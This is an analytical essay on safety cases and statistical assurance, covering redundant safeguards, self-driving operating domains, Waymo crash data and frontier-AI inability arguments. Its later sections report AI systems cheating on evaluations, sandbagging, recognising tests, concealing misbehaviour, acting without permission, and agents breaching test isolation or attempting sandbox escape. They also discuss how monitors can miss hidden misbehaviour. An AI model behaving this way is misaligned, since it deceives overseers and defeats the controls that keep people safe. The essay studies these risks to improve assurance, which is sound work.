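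To use the formula, the assessor must state how much dependence she expects, which is better than silently assuming none. But β depends on how often crises occur as well as on the pharmacist and the nurse. If crises make up only 0.2% of use, β falls to about 21%. β also doesn't identify the cause of the dependence, which usually has to be known before it can be removed. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They note that hardware designers look for such shared causes and change the design to remove them, and suggest that software needs equivalent techniques.

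#### Put the context into the model

If the assessor knows that staffing crises are the cause, she can model them directly. She needs the share of use that occurs during crises and each safeguard's failure rate in each context. The context sum, or a Bayesian network with a node for staffing, then gives the right probability of joint failure without any covariance or β. When the mix of contexts changes, she only has to update the shares.

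Rare contexts often account for most of the risk, but it is hard to get enough data on them. If 2% of days are crises, the hospital has about seven a year. Suppose conditions on a given day affect every check, so each day counts as a single observation. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 30 crisis days without a failure, which would take about four years, to show that a safeguard fails on at most 10% of crisis days. If the safeguard's real failure rate is 45%, it would almost certainly not pass. Exercises are quicker, but they rely on staff behaving as they would in a real crisis.

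The method also works only for contexts that somebody has thought of and included. The Ariane engineers had the new trajectory available but decided to leave it out. A safety case can include a context for "everything else", but the failure rate there has to be a cautious guess. The case also needs separate support for two side-claims, that the contexts cover all expected use and that the safeguards fail independently within each context. If both safeguards fail more often in the worst crises, even the figure of 1 in 250 is too low.

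#### Write a separate case for each context

The last option is to avoid averaging, since a patient admitted during a crisis gets no benefit from the ordinary days that make up 98% of the average. The hospital could write one safety case for ordinary days, when both safeguards fail for 1 dangerous draft in a million, and another for crises, when both fail for about 1 in 5. The first rate might be acceptable but the second certainly isn't, and neither is visible in the overall rate of 1 in 250.

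The obvious response is to turn the drafting system off during a crisis, but the case for ordinary days must then also assume that somebody notices the crisis and turns the system off. If nobody does so in 1 crisis in 10, both safeguards will fail for about 1 in 2,400 of the dangerous drafts that the system still produces. This is a tenth of the earlier rate but still far above one in a million. The new assumption may also depend on the old ones, because the person who has to declare a staffing crisis is probably among those too busy to check the orders.

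## Can coverage be estimated for AI with a bounded operating domain?

Turning off the hospital's drafting system in a staffing crisis limits it to conditions that its safety case covers. Companies that build self-driving cars set such limits from the start by writing down an operating domain, the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. The standard ISO 21448 addresses hazards that come from the limits of a car's technology, or from misuse, when nothing has broken. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of ways to generate test scenarios, the standard requires those scenarios to represent the whole operating domain as well as foreseeable misuse.

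An operating domain turns assumptions about the environment into conditions that a self-driving car can check. Nobody can guarantee that it won't snow, but a car whose domain excludes snow can watch for it and pull over. If there would be snow on 1% of trips and the car recognises it on 99% of those, it drives through snow on 1 trip in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. The safety case has to show that the car detects snow and stops safely, both of which engineers can test.

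Some conditions are easier to check than others. A car can compare its position with a map, but it has to recognise a construction site from its sensors. If it misses the cones, it won't know that it has left its domain. An operator who finds such a weakness can shrink the domain. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news story, federal records showed no Waymo incidents involving freeway construction in Phoenix.

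The list of permitted conditions doesn't include how often each one occurs, and it can't cover everything that other people do. In San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless Cruise car that dragged the victim several yards. Such an accident can happen on a permitted street, at a permitted speed and in good weather. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, ask whether any training set would have included it.

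### Adding up the cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed a way to bring frequency into the estimate. Their method applies to classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". It divides the possible inputs into cells and estimates two numbers for each: the probability *p*ᵢ that an input in use falls in cell *i*, and the error rate *e*ᵢ within that cell. Then

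P(next input is misclassified) = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*e*ₘ.

This is the context sum again, with many small contexts. The probabilities *p*ᵢ together make up the operational profile.

This example of a pedestrian detector uses only three cells and invented figures. A company has tested the detector in one city and wants to use it in another, where nights are longer and wetter.

| Cell | Error rate | Share of images, first city | Errors per 100,000 images | Share of images, second city | Errors per 100,000 images |
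|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.01% | 90% | 9 | 70% | 7 |
| Dry night | 0.1% | 9% | 9 | 20% | 20 |
| Rainy night | 2% | 1% | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| **Total** | | 100% | **38** | 100% | **227** |

The detector makes six times as many errors in the second city, although its error rate in each cell is the same in both cities. Rainy nights account for just over half of the errors in the first city and almost nine-tenths in the second.

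The company could have predicted this before moving by sorting a sample of images from the second city by light and weather, without marking the pedestrians in them. But the calculation leaves out conditions that never occurred in the first city. If 1% of the second city's images show snow, and nobody knows how the detector performs in snow, a cautious assessor has to allow for up to 1,000 more errors per 100,000 images, over four times as many as all the other errors combined.

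#### How the method finds the numbers

Real cells are much smaller than "rainy night". Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed the method further and tested it on several datasets. It has four steps:

1. **Divide the inputs.** In real image collections, two images with different correct labels always differ by at least some minimum amount. If the cells are small enough compared with that minimum, all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label, so one labelled image settles the label for its whole cell.
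2. **Estimate the profile.** The method replaces each recorded input with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. The height of the total at a cell indicates how likely inputs are to fall there.
3. **Estimate the error rates.** It draws random inputs from each cell and counts how many the model gets wrong.
4. **Add up the products.**

Dong and colleagues take their main example from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. Each input is a point in a square, and the classifier assigns it to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. They also tried one dataset with sparser training data and one with denser data.

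| Dataset | Error rate on test data | Average over cells, all weighted equally | Average weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting by the profile raises the estimate by almost two-thirds. Most errors occur near the boundary between the two classes, and inputs are also most common there.

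The gap between the first and last columns is harder to explain. Dong and colleagues take it as a sign that the models are robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But the method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If the test data do too, their error rate is already an unbiased estimate of the figure in the last column, so the two should be close, yet for the sparse data they differ by a factor of almost ten.

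Empty cells are a more likely explanation. When a cell contains no labelled data, the method treats the model's own majority answer as correct, so if the model gets every input in that cell wrong, the method records no errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which is consistent with the gap being largest for the sparse dataset and smallest for the dense one. An assessor who chose the last column because its method is more sophisticated could therefore be getting the more optimistic estimate.

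#### From squares to robots

A photograph has too many pixels for anyone to test every cell. Dong and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers, estimated the profile from those numbers, and tested a random sample of cells. They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a tank, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and on a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs.

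In both cases, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from deliberately altered images. Adversarial training made the underwater vehicle's classifier more reliable. For the wheeled robot, it reduced average precision on the test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a developer who measured only robustness would have missed. They warn that a drop this large can make the classifier less reliable overall.

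The method depends on seven assumptions, which Dong and colleagues list and discuss.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels differ by a minimum amount that the data reveal | New data may contain a closer pair |
| The data follow the operational profile | Developers often collect balanced data so that the model learns every category |
| All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label | The cells may be too large if the minimum was wrong |
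| The model beats random guessing in every cell | It may be mostly wrong in some regions |
| Inputs are evenly spread within each cell | Natural variation, such as lighting, may favour some inputs |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | The same data influence the estimates for many cells |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from sampling the cells | The estimates of the profile and the error rates may be poor |

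They consider the independence assumption hard to justify in practice, and it has a large effect on the results. In the main example, the estimated error rate is 0.4891% and its 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%. The bound is so close because independent errors in 62,500 cells mostly cancel out. But each bump in the profile is wide enough to cover dozens of cells in every direction, so an error in one cell's estimate will usually recur in its neighbours. (The published bound also fits the paper's formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If those figures really are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.)

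The 97.5% confidence is conditional on all seven assumptions being true. An assessor who assigns them a joint coverage of 0.90 can claim only about 88% confidence in the bound, and the method does not help her estimate that coverage.

A misclassified image doesn't always cause an accident. Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to work out how reliable the classifier has to be for the whole vehicle to be safe. The link between classification errors and accidents can be complicated. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path correctly. An error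 rate per image doesn't capture this problem, because it treats successive images as independent when a car's decisions depend on a sequence of them.

### Situations nobody has seen

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Under the standard, developers should make the chance of encountering an unknown hazardous scenario sufficiently small. It suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but doesn't provide the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), developing a sound method for finding and quantifying such scenarios is an open challenge. One difficulty is that the conditions that trigger them can depend on each other, such as darkness and ice on a winter evening.

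It seems impossible to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, but statisticians have had a way to do it since the 1950s. Suppose a company has sorted 10,000 recorded road situations into types, and 40 types occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next situation is of a new type is

40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%.

To see why, we can remove one record at random and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. It is missing only if the record is one of the 40, which happens 0.4% of the time. The next situation should be of an unseen type about as often.

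The 0.4% is the chance of a new type of situation, which may be harmless. If 1 in 50 of the new situations led to hazardous behaviour, the chance of an unknown hazard would be 0.008%, but the company has no data on that fraction. If it has to assume that they all would, it can claim only that the chance is around 0.4% or less. The estimate also depends on how finely the company defines its types. There will be few surprises if "pedestrian at night" is one type, but almost every situation will be new if each combination of clothing, speed and street is a separate type. Recordings from one city also can't show how common surprises will be in another.

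A type of condition that has occurred only once or twice isn't well tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from conditions never seen to those with too little data, and uses the result to decide where a model needs more data or should decline to answer. It applies the method to sensing devices, but the method would also suit a car that has driven in fog only twice.

#### When the rare cases don't run out

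Developers of self-driving cars usually deal with unknown hazards by driving until they meet one, fixing it and driving on. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that this method may never find enough hazards at an affordable cost if the events that trigger them have a heavy tail, meaning that very rare events together make up much of the total. Bloomfield and Rushby think difficult driving situations have such a tail.

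In two imaginary worlds, a car meets a hazard once every 1,000 miles. In each world, a company drives 10 million miles and perfectly fixes every type of hazard it meets.

| | Fewer, commoner hazards | More, rarer hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Each type occurs once in | 1 million miles | 1 billion miles |
| Hazards met in 10 million miles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Types met exactly once | About 0 | About 9,900 |
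| Share of the risk left after the fixes | Less than 0.01% | 99% |

In the second world, the company has fixed almost 10,000 problems and is hardly any safer. Its engineers may not notice, because they have been busy and every fix worked. They could see it in the fourth row, because the Good-Turing estimate is close to 100% when nearly every hazard they meet is new. More driving of the same kind won't be enough to find the remaining hazards. Real roads are presumably somewhere between the two worlds, and a developer who keeps a consistent log of hazards can estimate where.

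### What 271 million miles support

Waymo publishes the crash record of its cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas by the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 crashes instead of 58).

The figures for human drivers come from police reports. Waymo adjusts them for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting is the same correction as matching a test set to the operational profile, but Waymo can't make it for every factor. For example, crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo lacks the data on human mileage needed to adjust for time of day.

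Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion from less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo logged between 2021 and 2024. It estimated how many of Waymo's crashes the police would have recorded if a human had been driving. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The IIHS could calculate a meaningful rate only for Waymo because no other company had volunteered its mileage, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*.

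Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly shows the value of automatic braking. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses this objection. It compared 25 million Waymo miles with recent car models and still found 90% fewer injury claims. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in the same article that safety dashboards can play down unusual cases and minor incidents. Averages can't resolve this objection, since an unusual case hardly affects them.

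Waymo's record doesn't yet support a claim about deaths. By the calculation described earlier, a developer needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show that its cars are no worse than American drivers, and Waymo has driven almost that far. But at least one person has died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was fatally struck by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also uses a national death rate, which Waymo advises against because risk varies so much between places. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate result on fatal crashes.

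#### A new city

A new city changes the cells' shares *p*ᵢ and may add new cells. The five areas give some idea of how much that matters. The last two columns below are calculated from Waymo's figures.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, humans | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of having none at that rate |
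|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 9 | 0.01% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 32 | Practically zero |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 10 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 4 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 2 | 15% |

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same record, so the Atlanta result is weak evidence on its own. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the institute cautioned that the Austin sample was small.

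The column for Waymo's injury crashes is more encouraging. The human rate in the worst area is more than three times the rate in the best, while Waymo's highest rate is less than twice its lowest. The conditions that make San Francisco so much harder than Phoenix for human drivers seem to affect Waymo's cars much less, which is some reason to expect the cars to do well elsewhere.

But for a claim about the next city, the sample is five cities, not 271 million miles. If the assessor treats them as a random sample, five successes out of five rule out, at the 95% level, only a failure rate above 45%. They aren't a random sample, because Waymo chose them, and none gets much snow. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company operates in 15 American cities, so the published comparison covers a minority of them. The comparison also excludes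 freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for one to be made.

#### A new software version

New software changes the error rates *e*ᵢ, possibly in every cell. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version alone has too few. The 95% therefore describes an average over several years of software versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown.

The company had about one serious crash per 90 million miles, and it drove 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If a new version had doubled the rate of serious crashes at the start of April, the expected number for those three months would have risen from 0.55 to 1.1, a change too small to detect from the crash count. A doubling in crashes with any injury, from about 34 to 67, would be obvious, but the injury count wouldn't reveal a fault that causes only rare and severe crashes.

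Before each release, Waymo tests the software and hardware against acceptance criteria covering the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation. In its safety case, Waymo explains why meeting these criteria means the risk is reasonable. It then uses the crash record to check this process. Waymo argues that each good result increases confidence that the process will work for the next version or city, but doesn't claim that the record proves a new version safe.

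This bases confidence on the process's track record, which is one of the arguments Littlewood and Strigini examined. By their formula, after 50 successful releases out of 50, the next has a 1 in 52 chance of falling short. That may be good enough for a taxi service that can withdraw a bad version quickly. But the formula assumes that someone can tell which releases succeeded, and judging by the numbers above, nobody can do that for serious crashes. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) adds that the institute considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for tracking a large expansion.

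### Trusting the guard or the driver

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather not depend on such statistics. They believe the public will expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and they quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought ten times would be "nowhere near good enough". By Waymo's figures for serious crashes, its cars are about 20 times safer than human drivers. American drivers cause a little over 10 deaths per billion miles, so at 25 miles per hour a car that was 100 times safer would cause two or three deaths in a billion hours. That rate is close to the target for airliners, which testing alone cannot demonstrate.

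Aircraft makers also rely on prior confidence in their software, because engineers understand how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand a neural network with millions of learned weights this way, so they propose a "dependability perspective" that trusts the learned component as little as possible. A simpler system, the guard, checks what the learned component does and overrides it when necessary.

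This works very well when the guard needs no AI. One of their examples is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. Conventional navigation software can detect when the drone is about to leave, and conventional guidance software can turn it back. The safety case needs no error rate for the learned pilot, however strange the situations it meets. It does assume that the drone can't hurt anyone inside the block, which somebody can check in advance. Designers can sometimes change a system to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

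A car on a public road is harder to guard, because whether a manoeuvre is safe depends on where other road users are. The guard has to perceive them, and perception is the part that depends on machine learning. If the guard relies on the car's own picture of the road and a pedestrian is missing from it, the guard may approve a manoeuvre that hits her. A guard could use conventional emergency braking instead, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

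The argument for measuring the learned component is strongest here. Waymo points out that automatic braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. Braking therefore prevents roughly one crash in eight, compared with Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. The comparison is rough because the braking figures come from cars with human drivers, who make different mistakes. But if the safety case doesn't count the learned driver's contribution, it leaves out most of what seems to make the car safe.

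Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches are needed and describe a spectrum between them. For cars, they suggest three layers, modelled on nuclear power stations: a learned driver, a separate learned system focused on safety, and a conventional emergency system as the last resort. They warn against multiplying the failure rates of the two learned layers, since both may fail in the same difficult situations. The second layer is still useful because it reduces the need for emergency interventions such as sudden braking, which is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous.

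A guard can also reduce the evidence needed for the learned component. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars cause fewer than one fatal crash in a billion miles. Without a guard, the rule of three requires 3 billion miles without a fatal crash. If an emergency system stops nine in ten of the fatal crashes that the learned layers would cause, the target allows those layers to fail up to once in 100 million miles, and 300 million miles without such a failure are enough. The company would have to count every successful intervention by the emergency system as a failure of the learned layers. As with the pilots of the 737 MAX, it would also have to measure the nine-in-ten success rate in the situations where those layers fail, such as rainy nights, rather than in a braking test on a dry track.

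## Which assumptions support safety cases for general-purpose models, and have they held?

A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of the list of streets, speeds and weather in which a self-driving car may drive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual context as widespread deployment, in which many people interact with the model in an open-ended way. Nobody can divide that use into situations and weight each one by how often it occurs. Writers of safety cases for these models have therefore often started from a simpler claim, called an inability argument, that the model is too weak to do serious harm whatever anyone asks of it. If the argument is sound, the assessor hardly needs to know who the users are.

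*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for cyberattacks as a proof of concept that developers could fill in, not as a finished case for a real model.

### What the inability template takes for granted

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists threat models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise looks for weaknesses in the software of critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

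The developer then replaces the real attack with proxy tasks called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. If the model scores below an apprentice's level on two sets of challenges, one about finding weaknesses and the other about exploiting them, the developer infers that it wouldn't help much with the real attack.

The developer cannot write test tasks for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it promises to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary.

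| Assumption | What depends on it | Doubts that Goemans and colleagues raise |
|---|---|---|
| Tests bring out the model's full ability | A low score means low ability | Attackers may have better training data; a model may underperform on purpose |
| Proxy tasks stand for real attacks | Low ability in tests means little help to an attacker | Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly on; skills may combine |
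| The threat models are complete | Little help in the listed attacks means little help in any conventional attack | Governments may keep methods of attack secret |
| The developer catches novel attacks in time | Attacks that no test covers do little harm | Harm may spread too fast; shutting a model down is costly |

Goemans and colleagues assume three side-claims without evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, which is true by definition. But the definition only moves the doubt elsewhere, as with Powell's network, which couldn't fail because every unit owned its own cable. If the developer forgets to list a well-known kind of attack, no test covers it, and a team watching for new kinds may not be looking for it either.

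The other two assumptions are that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and that it knows every important way a test can understate ability. There is no sampling frame for either. Goemans and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete is the core challenge for safety cases of this type.

The four assumptions also refer to particular users, tools and means of access, all of which can change. For example, Goemans and colleagues note that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and the developer can no longer take the model offline. If an assessor is 90% confident in a case for a model that stays on the developer's servers, and puts the chance of the weights leaking at 5%, she can claim an overall confidence of 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

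### An ability of 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its usual measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

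| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row is wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

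Goemans and colleagues list two ways in which a test can understate a model's ability. Either the evaluators don't try hard enough to draw it out, or the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Cheating fits neither description well. Sol wasn't trying to fail, and METR's evaluators may have done everything right, but when a model cheats on a task nobody learns whether it could have solved the task honestly. So their assumption that the two causes cover everything important now looks doubtful. (METR does think that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so one could stretch the first cause to include it.)

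The scoring rule matters even more in a safety case about cyberattacks, which depends on the model being unable to exploit flaws in other people's software. An assessor who counted such an exploit as a failure would lower the model's score for showing the skill she was testing.

METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is sensible, but instead of assuming that the test worked, METR had to assume that the trend continued and that OpenAI's scores were sound.

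### Proxies, attackers and the power to stop

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own with software tools) coordinated during a cybersecurity test and got into production infrastructure. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts much of the world's openly shared AI software. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's "most severe" incident to date.

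The incident matters for the proxy tasks because one agent's score on separate challenges is weak evidence of what hundreds of agents can do together. Goemans and colleagues had warned that "interaction effects" might make a total score misleading. Here the error would be dangerous because the proxy would understate the real ability.

It also falls outside their threat models, which all assume a human attacker, from a novice to a state, with the AI only helping. In 2024 they considered AI systems that act as attackers themselves speculative and left them to later research. A full safety case would cover loss of control in a separate branch, so the incident doesn't refute the whole scheme. But anyone who had relied on the cyber branch alone to understand how a model might contribute to cyberattacks would have missed this possibility.

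Another shortcut in the threat modelling is to test only the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that can't help a beginner with a simple attack is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumption holds for a person learning step by step, but a model might be able to do things a beginner can't, even if it fails at tasks a beginner finds easy.

The evidence on the fourth assumption, that the developer would act in time, is more encouraging. Earlier, the willingness of a company to shut down an unsafe system appeared as an assumption without a sampling frame, unless the company had faced the choice many times. OpenAI has now faced something like it at least four times in 2026:

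- It paused access to a long-running model after unexpected failures in internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).
- In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports.
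- In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them briefly gained internet access, reports Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.
- It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well it keeps to what people want. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems on the reasons.

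Four successes in four cases rule out only a failure rate above 53%, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three. The list is also subject to survivorship bias, because occasions on which a company should have stopped and didn't are much less likely to become public. The emergency protocol in the template requires withdrawing a product that customers are already paying for, which OpenAI did not do in any of the four cases.

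### Behaviour under test and behaviour in use

Inability arguments are becoming harder to make for the most capable models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the level at which its framework requires the strictest safeguards. A developer can't plausibly argue that such a model is too weak to do harm. Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives for a model that could do harm. The developer can argue that safeguards prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model reliably refrains from it (a trustworthiness argument).

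A trustworthiness argument assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens this assumption. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

How much this matters depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. In the worst case it always behaves well then, and misbehaves in a share *r* of the situations that it takes to be real. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the testers observe misbehaviour at the rate

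*m* = (1 − *a*) × *r*, so *r* = *m* ÷ (1 − *a*).

With *a* at 20.6%, the true rate is 1.26 times the measured one, which is a modest correction. With *a* at 95%, it is 20 times the measured one. If the testers see no misbehaviour in *n* tests, only the tests that the model didn't recognise tell them anything, and the rule of three becomes

*r* < 3 ÷ [*n*(1 − *a*)].

If the model never recognises a test, 3,000 clean tests put an upper bound of 0.1% on its rate of misbehaviour. The bound rises to about 0.13% if the model recognises 20.6% of the tests and to 2% if it recognises 95%, and there is no bound if it recognises them all.

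The correction can be too small for two reasons. First, researchers can look for signs of awareness in a model's reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down. Second, models probably recognise some tests more often than others. A test that gives a model the chance to do something dramatic probably looks more artificial than one about a routine chore, so *a* may be highest for the behaviour that worries people most. But a model that recognises a test may behave just as it would have otherwise, and then no correction is needed. The GPT-6.1 Astra results show that tests can still reveal bad behaviour. OpenAI found that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

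The newer evidence is mostly qualitative. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not give a percentage. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of the long-running model had produced novel failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

That gap can arise even if the model doesn't recognize tests. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If it takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps, a 10-step test will reveal this about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas a 10,000-step job will include at least one such action 63% of the time. OpenAI responded by building new evaluations from the failures and monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

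#### Reassured by bad behaviour

Sol cheated, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol had concealed misbehaviour. METR finds it reassuring that people noticed these faults, because this suggests that they would also notice something worse. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.

The reasoning is sound, but it is easy to take too far. Suppose, in an invented example, that an assessor gives the next model a 50% chance of behaving well, a 40% chance of misbehaving openly, and a 10% chance of misbehaving and hiding it. If she then sees no misbehaviour, she can rule out open misbehaviour, and her confidence that the model behaves well rises from 50% to 83%. But the chance of hidden misbehaviour also rises, from 10% to 17%. This is now all of her remaining doubt, and more monitoring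 of the same kind can't reduce it.

METR says that nobody can settle this by a traditional evaluation before deployment, because it takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### When the test environment is not sealed

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for decisions about deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, likewise covers models the company has deployed externally, and only in some cases those it uses internally. Both start when a model goes into use, but the Hugging Face incident happened during a test. The testers had assumed that the effects of the test would stay within the test environment, an assumption the template does not include.

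The assumption supports both the claim that testing is harmless and the claim that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. The second claim may not hold if a model can reach the outside world, because it may get help that the evaluators don't know about. For example, the agent whose escape led to the September pause had queried a public chatbot.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused any work in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It let individual workloads resume after checking them. In August, OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It isolated untrusted code more strictly and extended its monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. These measures did not prevent the September escape, which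 Singh attributes to a misconfiguration.

Training resumed on 1 October, with internet access removed for the most advanced models. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had also disclosed six further incidents in mid-September and set up a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

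The isolation assumption now has a record of violations, so an assessor could in principle estimate its coverage. To do this, she would have to divide the number of incidents by the number of runs. Asianet Newsable mentions tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they range from attempts to evade monitoring to hijacked websites, in both testing and real use.

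One figure is already a rate. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. This rate may not apply to ordinary work, but it shows how good a sandbox would have to be. In a million runs with the same rate there would be 15,000 attempts. For a 95% chance that none of them succeeds, the sandbox may let through at most about 1 attempt in 290,000:

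(1 − *q*)^15,000 = 0.95, so *q* ≈ 0.0000034.

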